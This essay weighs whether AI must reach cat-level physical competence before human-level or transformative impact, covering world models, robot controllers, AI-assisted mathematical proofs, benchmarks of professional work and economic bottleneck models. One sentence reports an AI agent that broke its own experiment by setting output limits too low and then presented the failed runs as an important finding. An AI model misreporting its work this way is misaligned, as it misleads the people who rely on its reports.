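AMI Labs has not announced a product. Its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, who previously worked on V-JEPA 2, said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). It has explored uses in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors. Begeek's *World models* (2026) says that even partners and suppliers of such companies sometimes don't know exactly what the companies are working on, and suggests that the secrecy is probably meant to avoid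 attracting competitors.

*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports a JEPA that learns to represent scenes, predict them and propose actions all at once, so it no longer has to begin its search with random movements. Compared with earlier JEPAs, it planned 32 times faster and raised success on tasks with a lot of object contact from 28.6% to 89.7%. On long tasks, success rose from 10.9% to 46.2%, so it still failed more than half the time.

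LeCun and three colleagues at New York University have worked on the brittleness. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes their world model, which keeps adjusting while it plans, as a cat does, to changes such as different lighting or an object that weighs less than expected.

Other companies are betting that generating pictures will work. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that learns from text, images, video and 3D scenes and can generate up to a minute of video. World Labs says the model improves steadily with more computing power and can help build simulations for training robots. We can't tell from the comparison with Cosmos whether LeCun's objection still holds for generators like this one.

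### Comparing a child's eyes with the internet's text

LeCun's main argument for starting with video is that a child takes in an enormous amount of data through the eyes. About two million nerve fibres connect the eyes to the brain, and he estimates that each carries around one byte per second. A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. In the keynote, he compared the child with a language model that has read nearly all the public text on the internet.

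| | Child's vision | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 57.6 million seconds | 30 trillion tokens |
| Bytes in each | 2 million | 2 to 3 |
| Total bytes | 115 trillion | 60 to 90 trillion |

Yann LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read. He concludes that text alone can't supply enough information for human-level intelligence.

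*Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) records an earlier version of LeCun's calculation, in which the child took in 50 times as much data as the largest language models. It assumed that each fibre carried ten bytes per second and that the models learned from about ten trillion tokens. LeCun has since cut the rate per fibre to one byte per second, and the amount of text has grown. If the totals are now equal, the quantity of data no longer explains why a child understands the physical world better than a language model does.

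A more basic objection is that most of what we see repeats what we saw a moment ago. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives 120 million bytes and learns almost nothing. *Will we run out of data?* (2022), a study of how much data remains for training AI, assumes that a second of video is worth about 30 tokens of text. At that rate, four years of sight would be worth 1.7 billion tokens, and the text in LeCun's comparison is around 17,000 times larger. For the two to be equal, each second would have to be worth about 520,000 tokens, as much as several novels. The figure of 30 tokens is only a rough guess, but even if the true figure were a thousand times higher, the text would still be worth more.

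LeCun's answer, according to Le's notes, is that this kind of learning needs redundancy. A network can predict a hidden part of a scene only if the visible part contains information about it. In random static, every dot is independent of the others, so a network has nothing to learn from it, however much data there is. He is right that redundancy lets networks learn from video, but that doesn't justify measuring learning in bytes.

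When Assran and colleagues increased V-JEPA 2's training collection from 2 million videos to 22 million, the model's average accuracy on six recognition tests rose by one percentage point. In a separate comparison, selecting the more useful scenes from a single large collection raised average accuracy by 1.4 points. Those tests measured only recognition, so more video might still help more with physical prediction.

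*Visual General Intelligence* (2026), a white paper that argues for making vision central to AI, accepts that repetitive video adds little. It points out that people compress the world when they describe it in writing, and that video isn't condensed in this way. A sentence can describe what happened in a room, while a recording also contains the lighting and every movement of the curtains. The paper therefore suggests that some kinds of visual intelligence may take 1,000 or even 10,000 times as much effective computation and data processing as learning from text. This gives developers a practical reason to start with language, regardless of the order in which animals developed these abilities.

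### Turning a language model into a robot controller

A vision-language-action model starts as a model trained on images and text. Developers then train it further on recordings of robots. Each recording includes camera images, an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and the movements that followed. The main difficulty is getting a model that produces words to produce movements for a robot arm.

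Google DeepMind's RT-2 solved this in 2023 by writing movements as text. It divided the range of each part of a movement into 256 numbered steps. If the gripper can move up to 5 centimetres left or right at a time, each step is about 0.4 millimetres, and moving 2 centimetres to the right is step 179. The model predicts "179" as it would predict a word. It does the same for the other directions, the rotation and the grip, and a simple program turns the numbers back into a movement.

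Many newer systems add a separate network, the action expert, which outputs smooth movements instead of numbered steps. In *ABot-M0* (2026), a language-trained model can predict movements as text, and an action expert uses that model's internal activations to refine random noise into a sequence of movements. *APT* (2026) compares two ways of connecting the language model to the expert. In designs like those of the company Physical Intelligence, the two exchange information at every layer, while in designs like Nvidia's GR00T, the expert receives only the output of the language model's last layer.

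### What a language-trained start contributes

Google DeepMind tested whether the original training on images and text matters by training two copies of a smaller version of RT-2 on the same robot data. One had already been trained on images and text, and the other started from random weights. In unfamiliar situations, the first succeeded over 40% of the time and the second about 9%.

*VLM4VLA* (2026) repeats the comparison with three newer networks on two simulated tests. In Calvin, a robot arm receives five instructions in a row, and the score is the average number it completes before failing. Simpler-Bridge measures how often an arm succeeds at tasks such as stacking blocks.

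| Test | Trained on images and text first | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Calvin, instructions completed out of 5 | 3.5–4.1 | 1.1–1.8 |
| Simpler-Bridge, success rate | 47–55% | 14.5–18% |

*StarVLA-α* (2026) also found that networks trained from scratch did much worse on every test, and that better image-and-text models generally made better robot controllers. In *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) show that developers can lose this advantage by retraining the whole model on robot-related tasks. This worked less reliably than LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Much of what helps the robot therefore comes from image-and-text training, before the model learns anything about movement.

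These results count against the idea that knowledge from words and captions is useless without physical skill. They don't show that language was responsible, though, because the models had also learned from a huge number of pictures, whereas a network that starts from random numbers has to learn to see from robot recordings alone. To test the two orders fairly, researchers would need to compare an image-and-text model with an equally large model trained only on video, using the same robot data for both.

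*APT* gives some support to the animals' order, physical skill before language. It first trained the action expert on images and movements without instructions, then connected language. In almost all settings, the robots handled new instructions better than when they learned everything together. Adding language abruptly risked making the expert forget some of its skills, so *APT* used a gate to control how much language influences each movement. It may therefore be best to train language and movement separately before combining them, much as Assran and colleagues did with V-JEPA 2.

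The best-known commercial systems start from language-trained models. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in 2025, uses one model to plan a task in words and another to carry out the steps. The same year, Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model in homes that were not in its training data, where it cleaned kitchens and bedrooms with some mistakes. A model can learn from captions and text what a dirty plate is and where it belongs, which helps with such work. Gripping the plate firmly enough is a separate problem, and both companies still collect large numbers of robot recordings to address it.

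### Squirrels and ghosts

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks starting from language is a mistake. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence. He called language "a small veneer", much as Moravec had described abstract thought.

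Sutton argues that a squirrel learns from the results of its actions, whereas a language model learns what a person would say. In his view, the model therefore has no goal in the world and cannot find out from ordinary conversation whether it was right. Patel replied that training on text could give a model a reasonable starting point for learning by experience. Sutton answered that researchers had often started with human knowledge and later lost to those who let machines learn for themselves. He has since co-founded Oak Lab, which Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes as an attempt to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

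Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on AI, replied to the interview in *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025). He doubts that animals learn from scratch. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within an hour because evolution has already prepared its brain. It would not get far if it had to discover running by twitching its muscles at random. Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can train models on text from the internet. Karpathy calls this "our crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a point from which learning by trial and error can work.

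Karpathy describes language models as a different kind of mind from animals. He compares them to ghosts because they are made from human documents and have no bodies. He thinks developers might make them more like animals over time, or they might stay as different from animals as planes are from birds and still change the world. He says he is far from certain about this.

In the later interview *Andrej Karpathy*, Patel objected, like Erdil, that evolution mainly provides a way of learning, whereas training on text provides knowledge. Karpathy answered that it provides both, because a network must also develop general methods for completing patterns and solving problems in order to predict text. He thinks the facts it memorises may even get in the way.

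Karpathy had also tried the other order at OpenAI, where he worked on a project called Universe. Its programs tried to learn to use web pages by pressing keys and clicking at random until they earned a reward. They almost never earned one, so they had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now build such agents on top of language models, and the agents work much better. The systems that produced the mathematical proofs of 2026 also learned from text before they learned from their own attempts.

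Sutton responded to the example of mathematics by saying that working out the consequences of assumptions is very different from learning how the physical world behaves, which a system can only do by acting in it. Robots are therefore a better test of his view. Late in 2025, Physical Intelligence released a version of its model, π*0.6, that improved by practising tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry. It learned from experience, as Sutton recommends, but started from the kind of model he rejects as a starting point.

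### The dishwasher and the teenage driver

In his September keynote, LeCun again judged progress against the ten-year-old who can load a dishwasher, and also against a 17-year-old who can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, hardly ever crashing. AI developers have vast numbers of recordings of human drivers, yet LeCun pointed out that nobody has built a fully self-driving car or a general-purpose robot for the home. He also said that engineers can now build robots physically able to jump onto a cupboard as a cat does, but can't make them clever enough to do it on their own. If he is right, hardware is no longer the main obstacle.

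Robots can load a dishwasher under the right conditions. The American company Figure released a video of its humanoid robot doing so in September 2025. The robot had learned from recordings of people doing the task, which is different from working out where the plates go in an unfamiliar kitchen. A household still can't count on a robot to do whatever a ten-year-old could do in the kitchen. Interest in such machines has grown quickly, though. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) opens with Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who felt he was hitting a dead end after years of studying language models.

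Driverless cars are much further along. Engineers call a car Level 4 if it can drive itself within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city, and Level 5 if it can drive anywhere a person could. LeCun is right that there is no Level 5 car, but by spring 2025 Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in cars with nobody at the wheel.

LeCun says that the cars closest to Level 4 depend on extensive engineering, including explicit, hand-designed world models, and that imitating human drivers has not been enough. This supports his view that a machine needs a world model to act safely. It also means that engineers built a world model for driving without first building a machine with a cat's general abilities. A driverless car can avoid a cyclist at a busy junction, but it can't climb a step or pick up a cup.

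The teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours has already spent 17 years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do, so the 20 hours understate how much experience driving takes. It is fairer to compare the teenager with a system that has already learned from video or text and needs only a little practice, such as V-JEPA 2, which used 62 hours of robot recordings. Even then, the teenager is far ahead, because driving through traffic is much harder than moving a cup.

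A cat can't load a dishwasher or drive a car. Loading a dishwasher takes hands and some knowledge of what people use plates for, and driving takes an understanding of signs and the ability to guess what other drivers intend. These examples show that people learn new physical tasks far faster than machines do, but a robot could match a cat in every respect and still be unable to do either task.

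## What AI has achieved without animal-level physical skill

The sequence version of the cat argument is a forecast. LeCun said in December 2023 that cat-level or dog-level AI would probably arrive years before human-level AI. If human-level AI means a machine with all of a person's abilities, neither has arrived, and it is too early to judge the forecast. But the reasoning behind the argument also implies a narrower prediction. If abstract thought works only because an animal's skills support it, as Zador and colleagues hold, machines should not be able to reason like experts while they still cross a room worse than a cat.

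LeCun says no robot has matched a cat, but in November 2026 AI helped settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. It concerns the zeta function, which for any *s* greater than 1 is

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The same function is a product with one factor, 1/(1 − *p*⁻ˢ), for each prime *p*, so it contains information about how the primes are spread out. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and ask where it equals zero. Some zeros are easy to find, and Riemann conjectured that all the others have a real part of exactly 1/2. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that, if true, this would give the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from what we expect.

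On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The checking program rejects any step that does not follow from earlier ones by fixed rules.

A check like this could still mislead if the code proved a slightly different statement or relied on an extra assumption. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers ruled this out within a day by confirming that the theorem exactly matched a statement experts had already vetted and by running the proof through several independently written checkers. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof depends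 only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Understanding the proof is taking longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide written with AI help. It derives the hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, then reduces that bound to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. The Lean proof uses many published results, but Claude and Alpöge can't have copied the whole argument from a textbook, since mathematicians were still trying to write a readable version after the proof came out.

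Alpöge contributed more than the question. He says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A defender of the cat argument could therefore say that a person with a body supplied what the machine lacked.

Claude had less help in an earlier attempt. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August a member of staff told an unreleased version to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. We can't work out Alpöge's contribution by comparing the two attempts, because the model may have improved in between. But *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) notes that people with no formal expertise in mathematics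 have prompted AI agents to solve open problems. Those people can't have supplied much mathematical intuition.

### Calculations in theoretical physics

Chandra and colleagues wanted to know whether AI agents could do the calculations physicists do in their research. They collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists, each with an answer that was easy to check but hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring field considerably longer.

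One problem was about a kind of black hole in a four-dimensional curved space. An earlier paper had solved a similar problem in five dimensions. The agent had to rework that paper's equations for four dimensions and write a program to solve them, taking care near the points where the equations break down. This took one of the paper's authors about a day. Two of the weaker agents failed because they used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

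Each agent tried all the problems once with access to the web and once without.

| Model | Solved with the web, out of 50 | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's answers cost about $2.30 each. The researchers at first marked several correct answers wrong because the experts' solutions contained mistakes. With web access, the model failed only one problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. The solution required a loose reading of the question.

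Another problem, which GPT-6 Astra solved correctly, was about disturbances in a fluid flowing over a flat plate. A physicist would normally solve it by simulating the flow. But GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, did no better than guessing when it had to predict from video what moving objects would hit. LeCun is right that skill with the equations of physics is different from the ability to watch a scene and predict what will happen next, but the physics results show that a system can excel at the equations without an animal's skill at prediction.

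Chandra and colleagues describe their problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist applies known methods to a new case. They find agents worse at other parts of the job. When a problem turns out to be too hard, a good physicist looks for a simpler one that is still interesting, but agents rarely do. When asked to suggest problems, agents dwell on details that people find dull. These impressions come from the researchers' own experience, and they accept that others' may differ.

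### Longer tasks in software

Current models are reliable at short programming jobs. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 three attempts at each of 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. It succeeded in 58 of 63 attempts, with a median time of 5.4 minutes.

Longer tasks are harder because an early mistake can spoil hours of later work. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic's newest model spent 30 hours producing a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the model did not have to discover the main ideas, but it did have to turn an extremely long argument into code without leaving a gap.

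Errors may build up when a model works from its own earlier output. In a proof language, a checker can catch each error soon after the model makes it, so errors need not accumulate. Someone planning a research project or designing a poster gets no such immediate feedback.

### Ordinary professional work

AI does much worse at everyday office work than its record in mathematics might suggest. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judges the results by the standards it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in the latest round, from November, met the standard. That includes the two models in the title, which lead Epoch AI's overall ranking.

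The October round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to replacing anyone, because the remaining requirements may be the hardest, and a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

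When asked to run a small experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch AI's graphics, produced a cluttered chart where a human designer made a simple one. But Epoch AI had to drop a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and staff have now partly automated that step.

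Tests elsewhere give very different scores, depending on how much of a job the model has to complete by itself.

- OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, at about 40 minutes per task.
- Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and animation. Fable 5 matched or beat a paid professional on 15.8% of them. The best agent managed 2.5% when the test first came out.
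- The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes projects that would take several weeks, with the information scattered across thousands of emails, chat messages and files. Fable 5 met every requirement on only 3% of them.

Anthropic has replaced Fable 5 since the last two tests, so the current figures are probably higher.

None of this work needs a body, so poor physical skill can't explain the failures. A defender of the diagnostic version could say that the models lack something deeper that a cat has, such as the ability to learn from experience. There is some evidence for this. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models showed little sign of learning when they repeatedly played the complex board game Earthborne Rangers. The best models now win over 90% of runs at the basic level of another strategy game, *Slay the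 Spire*, which they struggled to beat six months earlier. But that improvement seems to have come from developers releasing better models, rather than from a model learning through practice, as a teenager does when learning to drive in 20 hours.

Narayanan's explanation, that AI improves fastest where a computer can grade its work, fits the results at least as well. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis than on tasks that called for judgment. Better ways to grade open-ended work would help test the two explanations. If models then become good at that work while robots remain clumsy, a lack of cat-level physical skill was not what held them back. If models still can't learn on the job, the view that AI must first reach animal-level intelligence will look stronger.

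### What remains of the forecast

AI reached expert-level abstract reasoning without first reaching cat-level competence, so Moravec was wrong to expect abstract reasoning to come last. The foundations of the models' reasoning may have come from people with bodies, but that would only explain how the order was reversed.

LeCun's own forecast has not been proved wrong, because it was about machines with all human abilities. No AI system can yet do the physical tasks that most people can, or learn new ones as quickly as a teenager. Even if physical tasks are excluded, Epoch AI's results are evidence that AI has not reached human-level generality.

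### What counts as general

Whether AI is close to human level depends a good deal on the standard. Andrew Gordon Wilson remarked in July that current systems beat most people at most problems solvable on paper. That is a fairly low standard, since most people can't do research-level physics at all. Even by this standard there are exceptions, such as the spatial problems on which people still beat the models tested.

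Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, sets a higher standard, which is that an AI be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. He thinks that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets it, but that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He notes that his definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

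Google DeepMind's framework from March 2026 has no single pass mark. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties:

- perception
- generation, meaning the production of outputs
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses
- problem solving
- social cognition

For each faculty, researchers would give the same tests to an AI system and a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then calculate the share of people the system outperforms. A high reasoning score can't make up for a low learning score, because Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some things most people can do.

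This framework is described as cognitive, but it partly covers physical skill because "generation" includes movements as well as speech and text. Speed of response is measured separately, since it depends on hardware as well as thought, though the framework notes that a self-driving car has to spot hazards quickly. A system that cannot control a body would therefore have a gap in its profile, but that gap would not require ranking it below an animal such as a cat.

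LeCun, who rejects the term "artificial general intelligence", sets the highest standard, since by human-level AI he means all human capabilities.

| Standard | Do physical tasks count? | Have current systems met it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson: most problems solvable on paper | No | Probably |
| Mollick: most intellectual tasks at a computer, at expert level | No | Almost, in his view |
| Burnell and colleagues: the full range of human cognitive abilities | Partly | Probably not, given the evidence on learning |
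| LeCun: everything people can do | Yes | No |

### Whether the standard has moved

LeCun has asked for physical competence since at least June 2023, when he contrasted the bar exam with the dishwasher. Language models were still poor at mathematics then, so he did not turn to household chores after AI became good at everything else, as critics might suspect. He was making the same comparison in September 2026.

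He has changed what he says about reasoning. In December 2023 he described a gap in AI's elementary logic. A system with that gap could hardly have helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and by October 2026 he was making an exception for mathematics and software. He still complains that AI only replays what people already know. The physics problems are a borderline case, because AI reached new answers with existing methods.

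His use of the cat comparison in the argument over AI safety is harder to defend. In 2024 he answered a warning about systems much smarter than people by saying that the field first needed a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. If "smarter" meant better at moving around and handling objects, he had not answered the warning, since a system could outthink people at mathematics and programming while being worse than a cat at those physical skills. If it meant more intelligent in general, the results of 2026 count against him.

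He could reply that a system has to understand the world and plan in it before it can escape anyone's control, and that proving theorems requires neither. The cat would then stand for planning and prediction. A robot's failure to jump onto a shelf would be weak evidence about how soon to worry, and tests of planning at a computer would be better evidence.

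## How far AI can transform the world while physical work stays human

Transformative AI is defined only by its effects on the world. The steam engines and power looms of the industrial revolution transformed the world with none of a cat's intelligence. This counts against the cat argument's conclusion that AI can't transform the world until it reaches human-level generality, which its proponents think is far off.

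A lack of physical skill could still limit what AI achieves. People need food, houses and medical care, and an AI that can do only desk work could design houses without increasing the number that get built. How much this limits AI depends on how much the economy depends on physical work that AI can't do.

### A model of the bottleneck

Economists have a standard formula for production that combines two kinds of work:

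*Y* = [*aC*ʳ + (1 − *a*)*P*ʳ]^(1/*r*).

*Y* is total output, *C* is the amount of cognitive work and *P* is the amount of physical work. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to cognitive work. The number *r* sets how easily one kind of work can replace the other. When *r* is below zero, production needs both kinds, as a building site needs both architects and bricklayers.

If *r* is −1, the formula becomes

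*Y* = 1 / (*a*/*C* + (1 − *a*)/*P*).

Suppose *C* and *P* both start at 1, so output is also 1. As AI makes cognitive work more plentiful while physical work stays the same, *a*/*C* shrinks towards zero, and output approaches 1/(1 − *a*) but never passes it.

| Cognitive work | Output if *a* = 0.5 | Output if *a* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the start) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.57 |
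| 100 | 1.98 | 4.81 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5 |

Unlimited cognitive work can therefore at most double output if *a* is 0.5, or multiply it by five if *a* is 0.8. When *a* is 0.5, the first tenfold increase in cognitive work delivers about four-fifths of the maximum gain.

The limit is very sensitive to *r*. For any *r* below zero it is (1 − *a*)^(1/*r*), so with *a* at 0.5, output could rise to at most 1.26 times its starting level if *r* were −3, but to 8 times if *r* were −1/3. If *r* is zero or above, there is no limit. The formula also applies only while the amount of physical work stays fixed, and the limit doubles if that amount doubles.

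### Estimating the two numbers

At the starting point, *a* equals the share of income that goes to cognitive work, so wages are a rough guide to it. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, classified every occupation in the United States and found that people could do 37% of jobs entirely from home. Those jobs account for 46% of wages. If *a* is 0.46 and *r* is −1, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by about 85%. Poorer countries have a smaller share of such jobs, so they would gain less.

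According to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*, Dingel and Neiman regard 37% as an upper bound on the share of jobs that people can do entirely from home. But many of the other jobs also include cognitive work. A surgeon decides whether to operate, and a site manager plans the week's deliveries. Counting only jobs that people can do from home therefore leaves out some of the work AI could take over.

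Matthew Barnett, in a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, counted tasks instead of jobs. He used GPT-4o to label every task in a US government database of occupations, and it classified 34% of them as doable remotely. Only about 13% of occupations had top five tasks that could all be done remotely. If AI took over all remote tasks, most people would therefore lose part of their job before losing all of it.

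Barnett then used the same formula to estimate the effect on the US economy. He considered two values for the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − *r*). He borrowed the pessimistic value, 0.5 (*r* = −1), from research on how readily people substitute other goods for food. The optimistic value was 10 (*r* = 0.9). In both cases AI multiplied the remote workforce by 100 to 1,000, and half of the people it displaced moved into in-person work.

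Output roughly doubled in the pessimistic case and grew more than tenfold in the optimistic one. We can check the first result by hand. With *a* at 0.34, the limit is about 1.5. Displaced workers who take in-person jobs increase physical work by about a quarter, which raises the limit to 1.9. If the economy doubled within a decade, it would grow by over 7% a year, far faster than the US economy normally grows.

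Barnett thinks the optimistic case is more likely, mainly because of what happened during the pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to remote work in 2020, yet output fell by only about 9%, and he argues that it would have fallen less if millions of people had not stopped working. But the jobs that moved online were the ones easiest to do from home, so their success is weak evidence about whether more accountants could make up for a shortage of nurses. Government spending also supported the economy that year.

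Another problem with applying one value of *r* to a thousandfold increase is that substitution gets harder as cognitive work grows. When cognitive work first becomes cheap, customers can switch to products that need a lot of it, so substitution looks easy. Once they have switched, the remaining physical work is work that even those products need, and it is much harder to replace. Dingel and Neiman warned of "important complementarities" between the two kinds of job in a summary for CEPR, a network of economists. An *r* below zero therefore seems the safer assumption for very large increases in cognitive work.

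Science already shows signs of such a bottleneck. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as doing experiments and collecting data, and 41% had a longer backlog of untested hypotheses. The survey may have included too many frequent AI users because its participants came from online panels. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford who builds automated laboratories, told Hall that these laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

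### AI that speeds up AI research

AI research is unusual because researchers can do nearly all of it at a computer. If AI speeds up this research, AI could improve quickly while still being unable to do physical work. Better AI might then solve the problems that hold robots back.

The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining whether this was happening at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

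The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't check the conclusion properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

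To double the pace of AI progress, researchers' own work must speed up by much more than a factor of two, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve partly because developers use more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, researchers must find better methods two to three times as fast to double overall progress. They also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, assumes that computing power for experiments matters about as much as labour, so labour must speed up by the square of two to three, or about four to nine times.

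Cotra raises her final guess to about ten times, because researchers use up the easiest ideas sooner when they work faster. Her assumption corresponds to *r* = 0 in the bottleneck model, so a shortage of computing power slows progress but never caps it. A stricter assumption would give a cap. Kwa, also of METR, considers the case where the work researchers do besides programming is a strict bottleneck. If that work takes up half of a researcher's time, even instant coding can at most double their output.

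In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra judged from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

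In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. At the end of November, however, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two companies may differ in how they use AI or how they measure progress, so neither result necessarily applies to the whole industry.

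AI can also greatly help researchers without being able to replace them. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. The agents ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement. This was an early test with a single technique for comparison.

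Faster AI research would not by itself get more physical work done. Construction workers would still have to build the data centres, and better models for desk work might not lead to better robot controllers. Collecting data about physical tasks also takes time and money, however fast the researchers think.

### AI that directs human hands

Even without better robots, AI could increase physical output by telling people what to do. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes workers who carry phones with cameras and microphones. An AI system could watch each worker, give specific advice in real time and coordinate everyone on a complicated project. The workers would supply the eyes, hands and balance the system lacked.

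Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They get there by multiplying three rough figures:

- Individual workers might become about twice as productive, since the best manual workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Better planning might make organisations about three times as productive, which is roughly how far top firms are ahead of average ones.
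- The number of manual workers might double as people lose their desk jobs.

The first two figures probably overlap, because some firms are more productive because they have better workers. Top firms may also have better machines, which advice can't provide. Davidson and Hadshar try to allow for this, and they call their analysis a rough research note. People may also refuse to work under constant surveillance, or follow instructions badly.

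But the idea matters even if the estimate is wrong. In the bottleneck model, making physical workers twice as productive raises the limit from two to four when *a* is 0.5 and *r* is −1. This could happen without robots learning to climb or grasp. The gain would happen only once, though, because people can work only so efficiently.

### Robots that build robots

Growth could continue beyond that point if AI helped design robots that could do physical work, including building more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that factories making only more factories and robots might double in roughly two years, since American manufacturing adds about half as much value each year as its buildings and equipment are worth. Better management by AI could shorten this.

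Their other method starts from the cost of a humanoid robot, which they put at about $100,000. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at the standard of the best workers, might do six times as much and earn $240,000 a year. It would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because someone would have to build new factories, then shorten it because AI would replace the human planners. Both methods give about a year. By comparison, the world's stock of robots last doubled in six years.

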